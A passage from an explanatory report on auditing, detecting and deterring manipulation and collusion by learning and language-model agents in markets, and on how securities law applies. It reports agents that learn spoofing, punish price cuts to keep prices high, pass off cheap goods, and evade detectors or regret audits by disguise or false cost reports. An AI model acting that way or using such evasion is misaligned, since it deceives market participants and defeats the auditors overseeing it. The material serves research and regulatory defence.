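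The guarantee also requires a great deal of data. For ten prices of up to 1, a target of 0.01, 95% confidence and at least a 1% chance of each price, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and a less cautious calculation might give a far lower one. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot of data and suggest the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

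### Who fails the audit

Hindsight regret would be simpler to calculate, but it only compares the seller's earnings with what a single fixed price would have earned. A seller can earn more than any fixed price would have and still be overcharging. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers offer different products, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. One seller, whose cost is 0.10, can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns about 0.178 a round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned with the best single price, so it has no hindsight regret. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes this missed gain.

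A manipulator can use the same gap to steer a seller into high prices. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues prove this for a market with two sellers, stable demand and no private information. If one seller uses a mean-based learning rule such as exponential weights, the other can lead it to charge more than the competitive price in a fixed share of rounds, and both end up with negligible hindsight regret. Both would pass an audit based on hindsight regret, but at least one must fail an audit based on calibrated regret, because if both had low calibrated regret, their prices would be close to competitive. The steered seller also earns more here than under competition, so the victims are the customers.

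In the three-action game, where the manipulator plays Up and then Down, steering does harm the target. The target ends with no hindsight regret but a calibrated regret of 0.45 a round, so an auditor could detect the harm by measuring calibrated regret but not hindsight regret. However, an auditor who tested both players this way would flag the target and not the manipulator. The manipulator has zero regret on both measures because, given what the target did, it could not have earned more by swapping either of its actions.

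In other cases the manipulator fails the audit. In the example of two firms that choose how much to produce, one user understates its cost as 3/8, so its agent produces 1/4 and the rival cuts back to 1/8. Given the rival's output, the first firm would have earned the most by producing 3/16, for a profit of 0.035 instead of 0.031. Its regret is therefore about 0.004 a round, while the rival has none because it responds as well as it can. Hartline and colleagues mention a similar result for prices, in which a manipulator leads a seller with low calibrated regret into high prices and would itself fail the audit.

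The two cases differ in how much the manipulator gives up to influence its target. Regret measures the profit an agent passed up, given what the others did. The firm that overproduces has regret because it gives up some profit in every round to keep its rival small. In the three-action game, the manipulator gives up nothing by playing Up, so the manipulation adds no regret. A target that responds badly has high regret whether or not anyone is exploiting it.

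A failed audit is therefore a reason to look more closely at a market, but is not enough to identify a culprit. Hartline adds that a seller who charges a high price to get its rivals to raise theirs looks the same in the data as one who charges too much out of ignorance.

Passing an audit is also limited evidence, because the audit tests one run of a program rather than the program itself. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a competitive program and a collusive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, and they prove that no test based only on the data could give a different result. By the same reasoning, an agent that would exploit a weak opponent can pass as long as it doesn't meet one.

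### Passing with the wrong costs

The regret calculation depends on the seller's cost, because a price that is too high for one cost may be right for a higher one. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but after a million rounds the sellers had usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. If the auditor thought the seller's cost could be as high as 0.30, the estimate dropped to about 0.003, and the seller would pass.

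These programs reached high prices through errors in learning, because stateless Q-learning does not account for the rival also changing its prices. Nobody had told them to disguise their costs, but the resulting prices happened to look competitive for a product that cost more to supply.

These estimates leave out the error margin. If the sellers spread their 1% of experiments evenly over the 19 possible prices, the formula gives a margin of about 150, while no seller could earn as much as 1 in a round. The audit, applied strictly, would have failed every seller in this simulation for lack of data. The example is good evidence that unknown costs can hide high prices, but it also suggests that the formal test is still far from practical use.

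Better information about costs would help, and Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that users enter. This would not stop a user from entering a false cost. In the production example, an output of 1/4 is optimal for a firm with a cost of 3/8, so a firm that falsely enters 3/8 and produces 1/4 has zero regret at the logged cost. An auditor would need independent evidence of costs, such as invoices, and would have to judge that evidence case by case.

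### Building the test into the program

Chassang and Ortner have proposed building low regret into the software instead of testing for it afterwards. As Hartline and colleagues describe it, each seller would attach a monitoring program, called a pricing wrapper, to its pricing algorithm, and the combination would have to satisfy a no-regret condition. The law could then prohibit any pricing program that runs without a wrapper.

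Sellers would have a reason of their own to install a wrapper that guaranteed low swap regret, because it would limit what a manipulator could take from them, at least in the simple repeated games for which theorists have proved this. A wrapper that guaranteed only low hindsight regret would leave them open to the steering described above.

### Forcing one agent to deviate

Logs show what happened, but a threat may work without anyone ever having to carry it out. If two sellers keep their prices high because each expects the other to punish a price cut, there may be no price cuts in the data. Tran and Yu's audit, published in October 2026, creates one:

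1. They stop a running market and make an exact copy of it, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single period, either by 10% or to whatever price would earn it the most in that period.
3. They let both markets continue and compare what the other seller does in each.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the forced cut lowers one seller's price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. Even without punishing, a seller in this game would follow 29% to 44% of the cut if it only maximised its current profit. Tran and Yu conclude that a seller punishes if its response is clearly larger than this and the cut is unprofitable.

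Language models choose their answers partly at random, so two copies of a market could drift apart by chance. To prevent this, the researchers gave both copies the same random seeds. To check that this worked, they also ran pairs of copies without any forced change. The copies gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of cases when the researchers ran the model themselves, but only in 23% to 45% when they used OpenAI's service, where the same seed doesn't always produce the same answer. The remaining randomness makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them.

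They also tested whether the audit would catch agents already known to punish. It caught Q-learners in a pricing game where earlier research had found punishment, and it caught language models instructed to punish. It missed one group of traders, who were instructed to punish whenever total order volume looked too high. Random orders from other traders triggered this rule so often that a forced deviation made hardly any difference. An agent that retaliates often and at the wrong times can therefore escape the test.

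The table shows some of the verdicts for pricing agents. Each agent played a copy of itself, except that the Q-learners had learned separately. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Agent | Price level | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | no | punishes |
| Small language model, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | yes | ignores its rival |
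| Same model, trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | no, even without a response | follows a fixed markup |
| Same model, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | yes | avoids cuts but doesn't punish them |
| Same model, trained against a rival that undercuts it | 1.16 | 1.00 | no | punishes |

The last two agents charge almost the same price and earn the same profit, so no test based on prices and profits could tell them apart. Tran and Yu distinguished them by putting one of each in the same market and forcing price cuts. The agent trained against an undercutting rival matched the other's cut for about five periods, and the cut lost money. The other agent ignored its rival's cut, so that cut was profitable. Unlike a regret audit, this test identified which of the two firms was keeping prices up.

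The last verdict in the table is less certain than it looks. Only four of the nine training runs produced an agent that punished cuts effectively. Even in those pairs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable while cuts of 20% lost money, so an auditor who tried only one size could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

The experiment also shows why weaker evidence can mislead. Earlier research had inferred punishment from a statistical link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same link in a model they had told to care only about the current period, which therefore had no reason to punish. The agents' written statements were also unreliable evidence, since several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but of the models not instructed to punish, only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

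### From punishment to exploitation

Tran and Yu tested for punishment, but a similar experiment could measure exploitation. In the market-maker example, an auditor could copy the market just after the trader's large purchase and run the copy without the small ones. The program would then buy the shares back at 100 and the trader would gain nothing, so the whole profit of 3,030 comes from the program's reaction to the small purchases. The comparison would identify the manipulator, the target and the amount of harm, and a regret audit doesn't reliably provide any of these.

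It would not show intent, which requires the further step of seeing whether the agent gives up the small purchases once they stop working.

The main obstacle is that the auditor needs a market it can copy. For a deployed agent, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the market or comparing similar markets, but the results would be less precise. The replica would also have to resemble the real market closely, because small differences can change what an agent does. When Tran and Yu added a line to the prompt giving a reference price of 1.34, twelve of the nineteen trained agents charged that price most of the time instead of the one they had learned. A one-period test can also miss an agent that reacts only to repeated deviations, and it could also miss a manipulator whose scheme takes many steps.

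### Watching the order book

An exchange already has much of what it needs to look for spoofing, because its records show which account placed, changed and cancelled each order. Cancelling is normal, so a detector has to look for combinations that honest trading rarely produces:

- large orders that almost never trade, from an account whose small orders often do
- large orders that disappear within a fraction of a second
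- large orders on one side of the book while the same account trades on the other
- the same sequence, repeated many times

Michael Coscia's trading matched all of these. An exchange can also work out how the order book would have looked without one account's orders. In the copper example, this would show that nearly all the apparent selling pressure came from one trader.

A learned detector can find such patterns without a list of them. The detector in *Learning Not to Spoof* scored the agent that had learned to spoof at 0.755 out of 1 and an honest policy at zero. Although it had trained only on a hand-written spoofing program, it recognised spoofing by an agent it had not seen before.

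But these scores come from one simulated market, so they are weak evidence of how many honest traders such a detector would flag on a real exchange. Real market makers cancel and replace orders all day, often in large sizes, so they would be much harder to distinguish from spoofers than a single honest policy in a simulator. Manipulators can also adapt their orders to avoid a detector, as Wang and Wellman have shown.

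Unlike a regret audit, surveillance points to the account that placed the suspicious orders. It is much weaker against manipulation that uses real trades. The two Norwegian day traders set off alarms by moving prices, not by cancelling orders. An exchange may also miss a scheme that profits elsewhere, such as one in which a trader loses money on the exchange to move a benchmark. To find that, someone would have to combine the exchange's records with the trader's other contracts.

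### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | Whom it identifies | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret audit | the seller's logs, with price probabilities and a range for its cost | prices that respond badly to the market | a seller that isn't competing, which may be the target | passes high prices that would suit a higher cost |
| Forced deviation | agents and a market that the auditor can copy | how one agent reacts to another | the agent that punishes | misses reactions to repeated or larger deviations |
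| Order-book surveillance | the exchange's records of every order and account | patterns typical of known tactics | the account that placed the orders | flags honest traders who cancel a lot, and misses new tactics |
| Computing a best response | the agent's decision rule and a small enough game | weaknesses that an opponent could exploit | a possible target | shows a weakness that nobody may be exploiting |

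The methods complement each other. Surveillance can run continuously on every account, while a forced-deviation test requires a separate experiment for each suspect. A regret audit could identify a market where something is wrong, and a forced-deviation test could then help establish who is responsible.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag innocent agents if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents manipulate others, and that a detector catches 90% of manipulators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

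| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other agents | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only about 9 of the 59 flags, or 15%, are correct. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest agents greatly outnumber manipulators. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more manipulators. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of honest agents, about 9 of 14 flags would be correct, whereas if it only improved by catching all ten manipulators, about 10 of 60 would be.

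A second test can achieve much the same. If an auditor gave the 59 flagged agents another test with the original error rates, about 8 manipulators and 2 or 3 honest agents would fail both. This works only if the two tests tend to make different mistakes. Two detectors that rely on cancellations would probably flag the same honest market makers, so the second would add little. A forced-deviation test relies on different evidence, and it would be easier to run on 59 agents than on 1,000.

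## Penalties and rule changes tested on learning agents

Detection restrains an agent only if it costs the agent more than the manipulation earned. If a scheme earns G, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F, the scheme stops paying when

pF > G

Suppose a scheme earns 10,000 and the exchange detects one scheme in twenty. The fine must then exceed 200,000. (These figures are invented.)

A delayed fine must be larger still, because reinforcement learners usually give less weight to later rewards. If a learner multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, a fine that arrives 200 steps later counts for only 13% of its size, so it must exceed about 1.5 million. A program that acts once a second takes 200 steps in under four minutes, whereas prosecutors charged Michael Coscia three years after he used his decoy orders. After a delay that long, no fine would affect what the program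 learns, so the fine would have to influence the program's owner, who can retrain the program or switch it off.

False alarms also raise the fine needed to deter manipulation, because an agent that risks a fine even when honest has less reason to stay honest. If the detector flags honest trading with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > G. With q at 1%, the fine needed in the first example rises to 250,000, and each honest agent pays 2,500 on average. This works like a tax on honest behaviour that looks suspicious, such as cancelling many orders, and a learner would do less of it.

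### Penalties that the learner has never met

These conditions apply to an agent that knows the odds of detection, but a learner responds only to the outcomes it has experienced. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, a learner that tries a scheme 20 times in training has a 36% chance of never being fined, in which case all its experience favours the scheme.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners to set prices, switched off learning, and gave each agent a new opponent. This opponent charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it and permanently lost the high prices. Each agent had trained with only one partner, and its responses to situations the pair had rarely reached were close to arbitrary. The threat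 therefore had little effect on agents that had never trained with it, but Q-learners might still be able to learn from such a threat during training.

In the same study, the agents could have earned 17.5% more on average against their original partners by departing from their usual prices in the best possible way, but they had never found out how. Similarly, an agent that doesn't manipulate others may never have tried, so its good behaviour doesn't show that it was deterred.

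The threat of retaliation can deter a learning agent if the agent is trained against that threat and its training objective includes later rewards. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied the model's previous price, so the rival matched every price cut one period later. Agents whose training reward included later profits learned to hold the monopoly price, while agents trained only on the current period's profit cut their prices to the competitive level.

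Frequent punishment early in training also seems to help agents learn to follow rules. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents could punish others that had eaten forbidden berries. When the environment contained twice as many forbidden berries, the agents ended up eating fewer of them, apparently because they had more early experience of the rule and its enforcement.

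*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) studies an outside planner that watches the learners' actions and hands out rewards and punishments, chosen for their effect on the learners' next updates. The planner thus uses opponent shaping as a regulator. In some games, the learners kept cooperating after the planner was switched off. In others, the planner had to keep intervening, although the rewards and punishments shrank over time.

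### Putting the detector into training

A firm can make the penalty immediate by building a detector into the agent's training. *Learning Not to Spoof* tries this on the agent that had learned to spoof in a simulated market. The detector reads the agent's last 20 order messages. It looks only at whether each message places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or to sell, and it returns a score s between 0 and 1. The study uses the score in two ways:

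- *In the reward.* When the agent closes a profitable position, it receives the profit multiplied by 1 − s. With a score of 0.8, a profit of $100 counts as $20.
- *In the choice of action.* The detector scores the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the software multiplies the action's learned value by 1 − s. The agent then chooses at random, favouring actions with higher adjusted values.

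Neither version imposes a loss. At worst, a flagged trade earns nothing or a flagged action looks worthless. Removing the gain can be enough to deter the scheme because the detector checks every step without delay. The table gives average daily results.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit ($) | Loss of each slower order-book reader ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hand-written policy | 0.000 | 517 | 1,654 |
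| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | 756,587 |
| Learner with detector in the reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | 86,130 |
| Learner with detector in the choice of action | 0.043 | 21,871 | 83,964 |

The guided learners earned about two thirds less profit than the unguided learner, but avoided its rare, very large losses. Byrd concludes that they traded profitably without spoofing. The last column makes this less certain. The readers lost 89% less to the guided learners than to the unguided one, but still about 50 times as much as when the honest policy traded in the same market. The guided learners may have found a much better honest strategy, or they may have kept misleading the readers in ways the detector missed.

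This detector ignores the size and price of orders, so an agent that earns more when its score is low might learn to hide a few very large decoys among harmless messages. Wang and Wellman's spoofing agent similarly learned to disguise itself as a market maker. Byrd suggests using several detectors together. Keeping one detector out of training would also help, because a low score from a detector that the agent trained against is weak evidence of good behaviour.

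### Boycotts and fines by other agents

Agents could also penalise each other without a regulator. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a boycott. A shared detector flags agents that break a rule, and the compliant agents then train on an altered reward:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − B × (average reward of the flagged agents)

Here rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward and B is the strength of the boycott. When there is one offender and B is 1, a compliant agent will give up one unit of its own reward if this lowers the offender's reward by more than one unit.

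In the main test, five agents gathered apples. The rule let each agent take at most three at a time, but one agent took up to five. When every agent followed the rule, each collected about 985 apples per episode on average.

| Strength of boycott | Apples for the offender | Apples per compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,063 | 976 |
| 0.5 | 1,014 | 964 |
| 1 | 892 | 950 |
| 1.5 | 872 | 949 |
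| 2 | 818 | 910 |

At a boycott strength of 1 or more, the offender collected fewer apples than it would have by complying. The boycott reduced the other four agents' harvest by 3% at a strength of 1 and by 7% at a strength of 2. When the offender also gathered faster than the others, a strength of 1.5 was needed to leave it worse off than if it had complied.

Sun and colleagues then used ten agents, of which eight always complied, to see how the boycott changed the choice facing the other two.

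| Choice of the two agents | Without boycott | With a boycott of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 728.1 each | 728.1 each |
| One breaks the rule | 935.0 for the offender, 677.4 for the other | 481.0 for the offender, 683.1 for the other |
| Both break the rule | 844.2 each | 677.8 each |

Without the boycott, breaking the rule gave each agent a higher payoff whatever the other did, so the only equilibrium was for both to break it. The boycott made complying the better choice in either case, so both agents complied in equilibrium. The advantage was small when the other agent broke the rule (683.1 for complying against 677.8 for breaking it).

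In the tests behind these two tables, a simple check on how many apples each agent took was enough to identify offenders without mistakes. The test with the faster offender needed a trained classifier, which was accurate but not perfect, and Sun and colleagues leave open how detection errors would affect the results. Wrongly flagging an agent could do great damage, because it would set the whole group against an innocent agent. A manipulator that could get a rival flagged would have a new way to profit. Each compliant agent would also collect more if it left the boycotting to others, so agents that chose their own rewards might not join the boycott.

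Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, make punishing worthwhile by letting the punisher keep the fine. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1.5, and its partner loses 0.5. In each round, an agent chooses its own move and may also name a move to fine. If the other agent makes that move, it loses 2 to the agent that named it. Without fines, defection is the only stable strategy, and some pairs of Q-learners settled on mutual defection. With fines, the pairs reached full cooperation after about 500 rounds. Fines also increased cooperation in groups of up to 128 agents.

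Full cooperation is not an equilibrium of the new game under these payoffs, however. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent earns 2 extra points a round by naming cooperation as the move to fine. The partner then gets −1 and would do better to defect. Because the punisher keeps the fine, it gains from correctly predicting any move by the other agent, including cooperation. The learners' cooperation may therefore depend on how they happened to explore.

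A punishment rule can itself be predictable enough to exploit. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), agents punish a defector less often if past punishment has failed to reduce its defections. This avoids wasted effort, but an agent that keeps defecting despite punishment could get the others to stop punishing it. Peer punishment may also protect an arrangement that harms outsiders, as when Tran and Yu's agents punished price cuts and so kept prices high for customers.

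Language-model agents might not choose peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of them deliberated over the rules for their own games. In 30 runs, no group proposed that an agent should give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's, and the penalties they did propose were for the system or an overseer to administer.

### Manipulating the incentives

Rewards that agents send each other are also signals, which a manipulator can fake or ignore. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) describes a method in which each agent learns to send others rewards that steer their learning to its own benefit. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked this method with simulated robots. In their main game, a robot earns a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but one or more others must first pull a lever, which reduces their reward by 1. Robots using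 the method can solve this problem by rewarding whoever pulls the lever.

In one attack, a robot sends all the others a reward of 50 whatever they do. Every action then looks equally good, so the others can't learn which ones work. Their success rate fell sharply once their initial exploration ended, after about 1,800 episodes. This is closer to sabotage than to exploitation, because the attacker also needs someone to open the door.

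In another attack, the attacking robot sends rewards as usual but ignores the ones it receives. It earned more than its partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, it reached its maximum payoff by defecting while its partner cooperated. In the door game, however, the group also learned the task sooner (with four robots, in 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000), perhaps because the attacker's refusal to pull the lever settled who had to do it. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also warns that sending rewards can leave cooperative agents open to exploitation.

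The fake rewards work because the receivers count any reward they receive without checking that the sender has given up anything to send it. If the rewards were real money, sending 50 at every step in a game worth 10 would soon ruin the attacker. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest a central unit to manage the exchanges, or agents that always explore to some extent, whatever others send them.

### Rules under which lying doesn't pay

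Some rules remove the gain from manipulation, so nobody has to detect it. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if each participant does best by reporting its true preferences, whatever the others report. A participant then gains nothing by predicting the others' behaviour.

The second-price auction has this property, because the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two small language models. Each auction had three bidders, who valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its true value in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one.

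This difference mattered less than it seems, because Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and any of these would beat a rival bid of 65 at the same price as an honest bid of 90. Inaccurate bidding would cost money against closer rivals, for instance if a bidder offered 100 and had to pay 95 for an item it valued at 90. The test does show that a model can fail to bid honestly in a strategy-proof auction, even though honest bidding is the safe strategy there.

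*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested five ways of matching applicants to places, such as job seekers to companies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the applicants. Each applicant knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

One of the mechanisms, deferred acceptance, works as follows:

1. Each applicant applies to the first choice on its list.
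2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and companies may drop an earlier applicant for a better one.
4. The matches become final when there are no more rejections.

An applicant loses nothing by applying to its real favourite first, because no company fills its place until the end. In the two settings comparable with an earlier human experiment, the models reported their preferences truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under the "Boston" mechanism, acceptances are final at once, so an applicant rejected by its first choice may find its second already filled. The models often misreported their preferences under this mechanism, as theory predicts.

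The models' truthfulness did not always match the theory, though. Gemini was truthful less often under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under a modified deferred acceptance mechanism that is not. GPT-5.2 also lied more under several of the mechanisms when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, so the wording of a rule may affect truthfulness as well as its mathematics. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons for longer might find more of the lies that improve its outcome.

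The guarantee also covers only a single use of the mechanism. Kolumbus and Nisan showed that when learning agents bid repeatedly in second-price auctions, users can gain by giving their agents false valuations.

### Deposits that a false claim forfeits

Where telling the truth isn't profitable by itself, a platform can ask sellers to stake money on their claims. Lei and colleagues added this option to their simulated market, in which GPT-4o sellers sometimes passed off cheap products as good ones. A seller could attach a warrant to a product by leaving a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and received the deposit if the claim was false.

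Without a challenge, a seller earns $6 by falsely selling a product as high-quality and $4 by selling a high-quality product honestly. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating on a warranted product earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so for a single product it earns less than honesty once p exceeds 25%. Over a whole round, a seller with $18 to spend can make nine cheap products or four good ones, which raises the threshold to about 53% unless the deposits come out of the same $18.

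| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Cheap products sold as good ones | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Each column averages only five runs. The incentives also don't fully explain the improvement. Warrants were optional and the buyers bought everything on sale, so a seller could have cheated without a warrant and kept the full $6. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can respond to a penalty it has only read about, so the sellers may have behaved better because their instructions described the deposits.

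Lei and colleagues also sent the sellers messages about financial trouble. When the messages were about platform fees or debt, cheating almost disappeared with warrants. When the messages described a price war, cheating was about as common with warrants (8 false sales per run) as without them (10).

### Order fees and batch auctions

An exchange could charge for cancelled orders to make decoys more expensive. *Learning Not to Spoof* offers a little evidence that a small charge is not enough, because its learner paid one for every message to the exchange and spoofed anyway. A larger charge might have stopped it, but would also cost honest firms money. At $1 per cancellation, Coscia's program would have paid about $5 for the sequence of copper trades described earlier. A market maker that cancels 98% of its orders, the rate his defence gave for high-frequency traders, would pay $49 for every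 order that trades. A charge based on the size of the cancelled order would fall more heavily on large decoys.

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at one price. This would remove much of the advantage of speed, which probably helped the spoofing learner withdraw its decoys in time. But if traders can see the waiting orders and cancel their own before the auction, decoys could still mislead them. The learner traded in a continuous market, so its behaviour there isn't evidence of how it would have done in batch auctions.

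### Restraining the manipulator or hardening the target

Most of these measures restrain the manipulator. Designers can instead make the target harder to exploit, for instance by giving it a learning rule with low swap regret or training it against attackers.

The figures in *Learning Not to Spoof* show why a firm might not restrain its own agent. The agent that used the detector when choosing its actions earned about $40,000 a day less than the unguided learner. The ten order-book readers together lost about $6.3 million a day less, while the thousand bystanders no longer received a windfall of almost the same size. The firm gives up income and gets little in return except fewer large losses. A regulator would probably have to require such detectors, which is one of Byrd's suggestions.

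The owner of a target has a better incentive to protect it, because the owner bears the burden of the protection and also benefits from it. The owner also doesn't need to identify the manipulator or prove intent. But the burden can be large, as it was for the simulated runner and for KataGo, and a trader that ignores the order book to avoid decoys loses useful information.

Changing the exploited program makes most sense when a single owner can easily fix the weakness. Timber Hill changed its repricing rule, and the exploit no longer worked for anyone. No single firm could have stopped Coscia's decoys from working, because many firms' programs shared the reaction he exploited, and that reaction was useful to them in an honest market.

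## Market-manipulation law and how it could apply to learned agents

Targets of manipulation depend largely on the law when they can't easily protect themselves, as with decoy orders. Much of manipulation law assumes that a person chose to mislead others, which may not be true when a learned agent places decoy orders.

Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade futures and rewards it only for profit. During training, the agent learns to sell at a better price by placing large buy orders and cancelling them within a second. Nobody at the firm asked for this, and at first nobody notices. The firm then connects the agent to a real exchange, where it does the same thing. The simulated trader in *Learning Not to Spoof* developed much the same strategy. Whether the firm has broken the law depends on where the exchange is and on what the firm's staff knew.

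### What American law requires

The broadest American ban is section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits manipulative or deceptive devices in securities trading. Liability requires a manipulative act and *scienter*, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Lower courts also accept recklessness, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading others.

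Futures come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. The Act's older ban on price manipulation is hard to use because the CFTC must show that the trader was able to influence the price, that the price became artificial, and that the trader caused this and specifically intended it. A rule the CFTC adopted in 2011, modelled on securities law, also covers reckless conduct.

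In 2010 Congress banned spoofing, which it defined as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The government doesn't have to show that the price moved or that anyone lost money, but the trader must have intended to cancel the order when placing it. The CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough.

Barr and colleagues argued in 2021 that both the manipulative act and scienter would be hard to prove against an agent like the one in the example. The act would be hard to prove because the Supreme Court has described manipulation as conduct intended to mislead investors, which makes purpose part of the act. Without that purpose, there is only a series of orders that anyone could have traded against and that the exchange allows traders to cancel. Manipulation is even harder to prove if the agent makes real purchases, as the two Norwegian day traders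 did. American courts disagree about whether genuine trades can be manipulative solely because of the trader's purpose.

Scienter is a problem because it is a legal test of a person's state of mind. The programmer wanted profit, and the trader who switched the agent on may have known nothing about the decoys. Joe Hall, a partner at the American law firm Davis Polk, writes in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and that AI agents threaten it "in a particularly direct way".

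An investigator could look for something like intent in the agent itself. With a copy of the agent and a realistic simulator, the investigator could rerun the market many times from the moment the agent placed a decoy. Moving the price towards the order would reveal more than a high cancellation rate, which would prove little. A market maker is usually willing to trade at the price it has quoted, whereas a spoofing agent would withdraw the order. If the agent was a Q-learner, its own estimates might even predict a loss whenever a decoy traded. These results would be good evidence of what the decoys were for, but the defendant is the firm, so they would mainly help to show what the firm could have found out.

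### Finding the intent in the firm

Prosecutors could infer the firm's intent from how it designed and tested the agent. No programmer can testify to writing the tactic, as Michael Coscia's did, because the agent learned it. But the firm may have test results in which the agent cancels large orders just before they would trade, or emails about an alert from the exchange. If staff saw the pattern and let the agent continue, the case looks much more like an ordinary manipulation case. A firm that avoids looking may still be liable, because American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge.

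Another approach is to attribute the learned agent's conduct to the firm. The Commodity Exchange Act already makes a firm liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This works well when an employee spoofs, because the employee has committed the full offence and the firm becomes liable for it. When software spoofs, a court can easily attribute the orders to the firm, but it must still establish who or what intended to cancel them.

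A recklessness standard avoids part of this problem. Learned spoofing is now a known risk, so a firm that trained and tested an agent only for profit before giving it access to an exchange would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the result. But recklessness requires much more than carelessness, and proving it isn't enough under the spoofing ban, which best describes the conduct.

The table gives the likely legal position of the firm in the example, depending on what its staff did. The entries are estimates because courts have decided few such cases.

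| Rule | Careful tests missed the spoofing | The firm skipped tests that would have shown it | The firm saw it and let the agent continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | probably no breach | probably no breach | probably a breach |
| US bans that cover recklessness | probably no breach | possibly a breach | probably a breach |
| EU and UK civil ban | probably a breach | probably a breach | probably a breach |

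American regulators can punish some firms for failing to supervise trading or to have risk controls, without showing that anyone meant to manipulate the market. Firms registered with the CFTC must supervise trading diligently, and brokers that give customers access to stock exchanges must have risk controls. But many firms that trade only their own money don't have to register with the CFTC, so the duty to supervise doesn't apply to them.

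American regulators have done little to adapt these rules to learned agents. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their existing obligations apply whether or not they use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 gives AI "surprisingly little attention", according to an opinion article in The Hill, *The SEC Can and Should Use AI to Create a Fairer Market* (2026). In the final article of his series for Davis Polk, Hall urges Congress to act promptly and warns against the trial-and-error enforcement that the US tried with cryptocurrency. The failed wire fraud prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers gives his view some support.

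### Article 12 and the British version

European law puts much less weight on intent. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades, orders and "any other behaviour" that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures an abnormal or artificial price. A trader has a defence only if they had legitimate reasons and their conduct fits a market practice that regulators have formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few.

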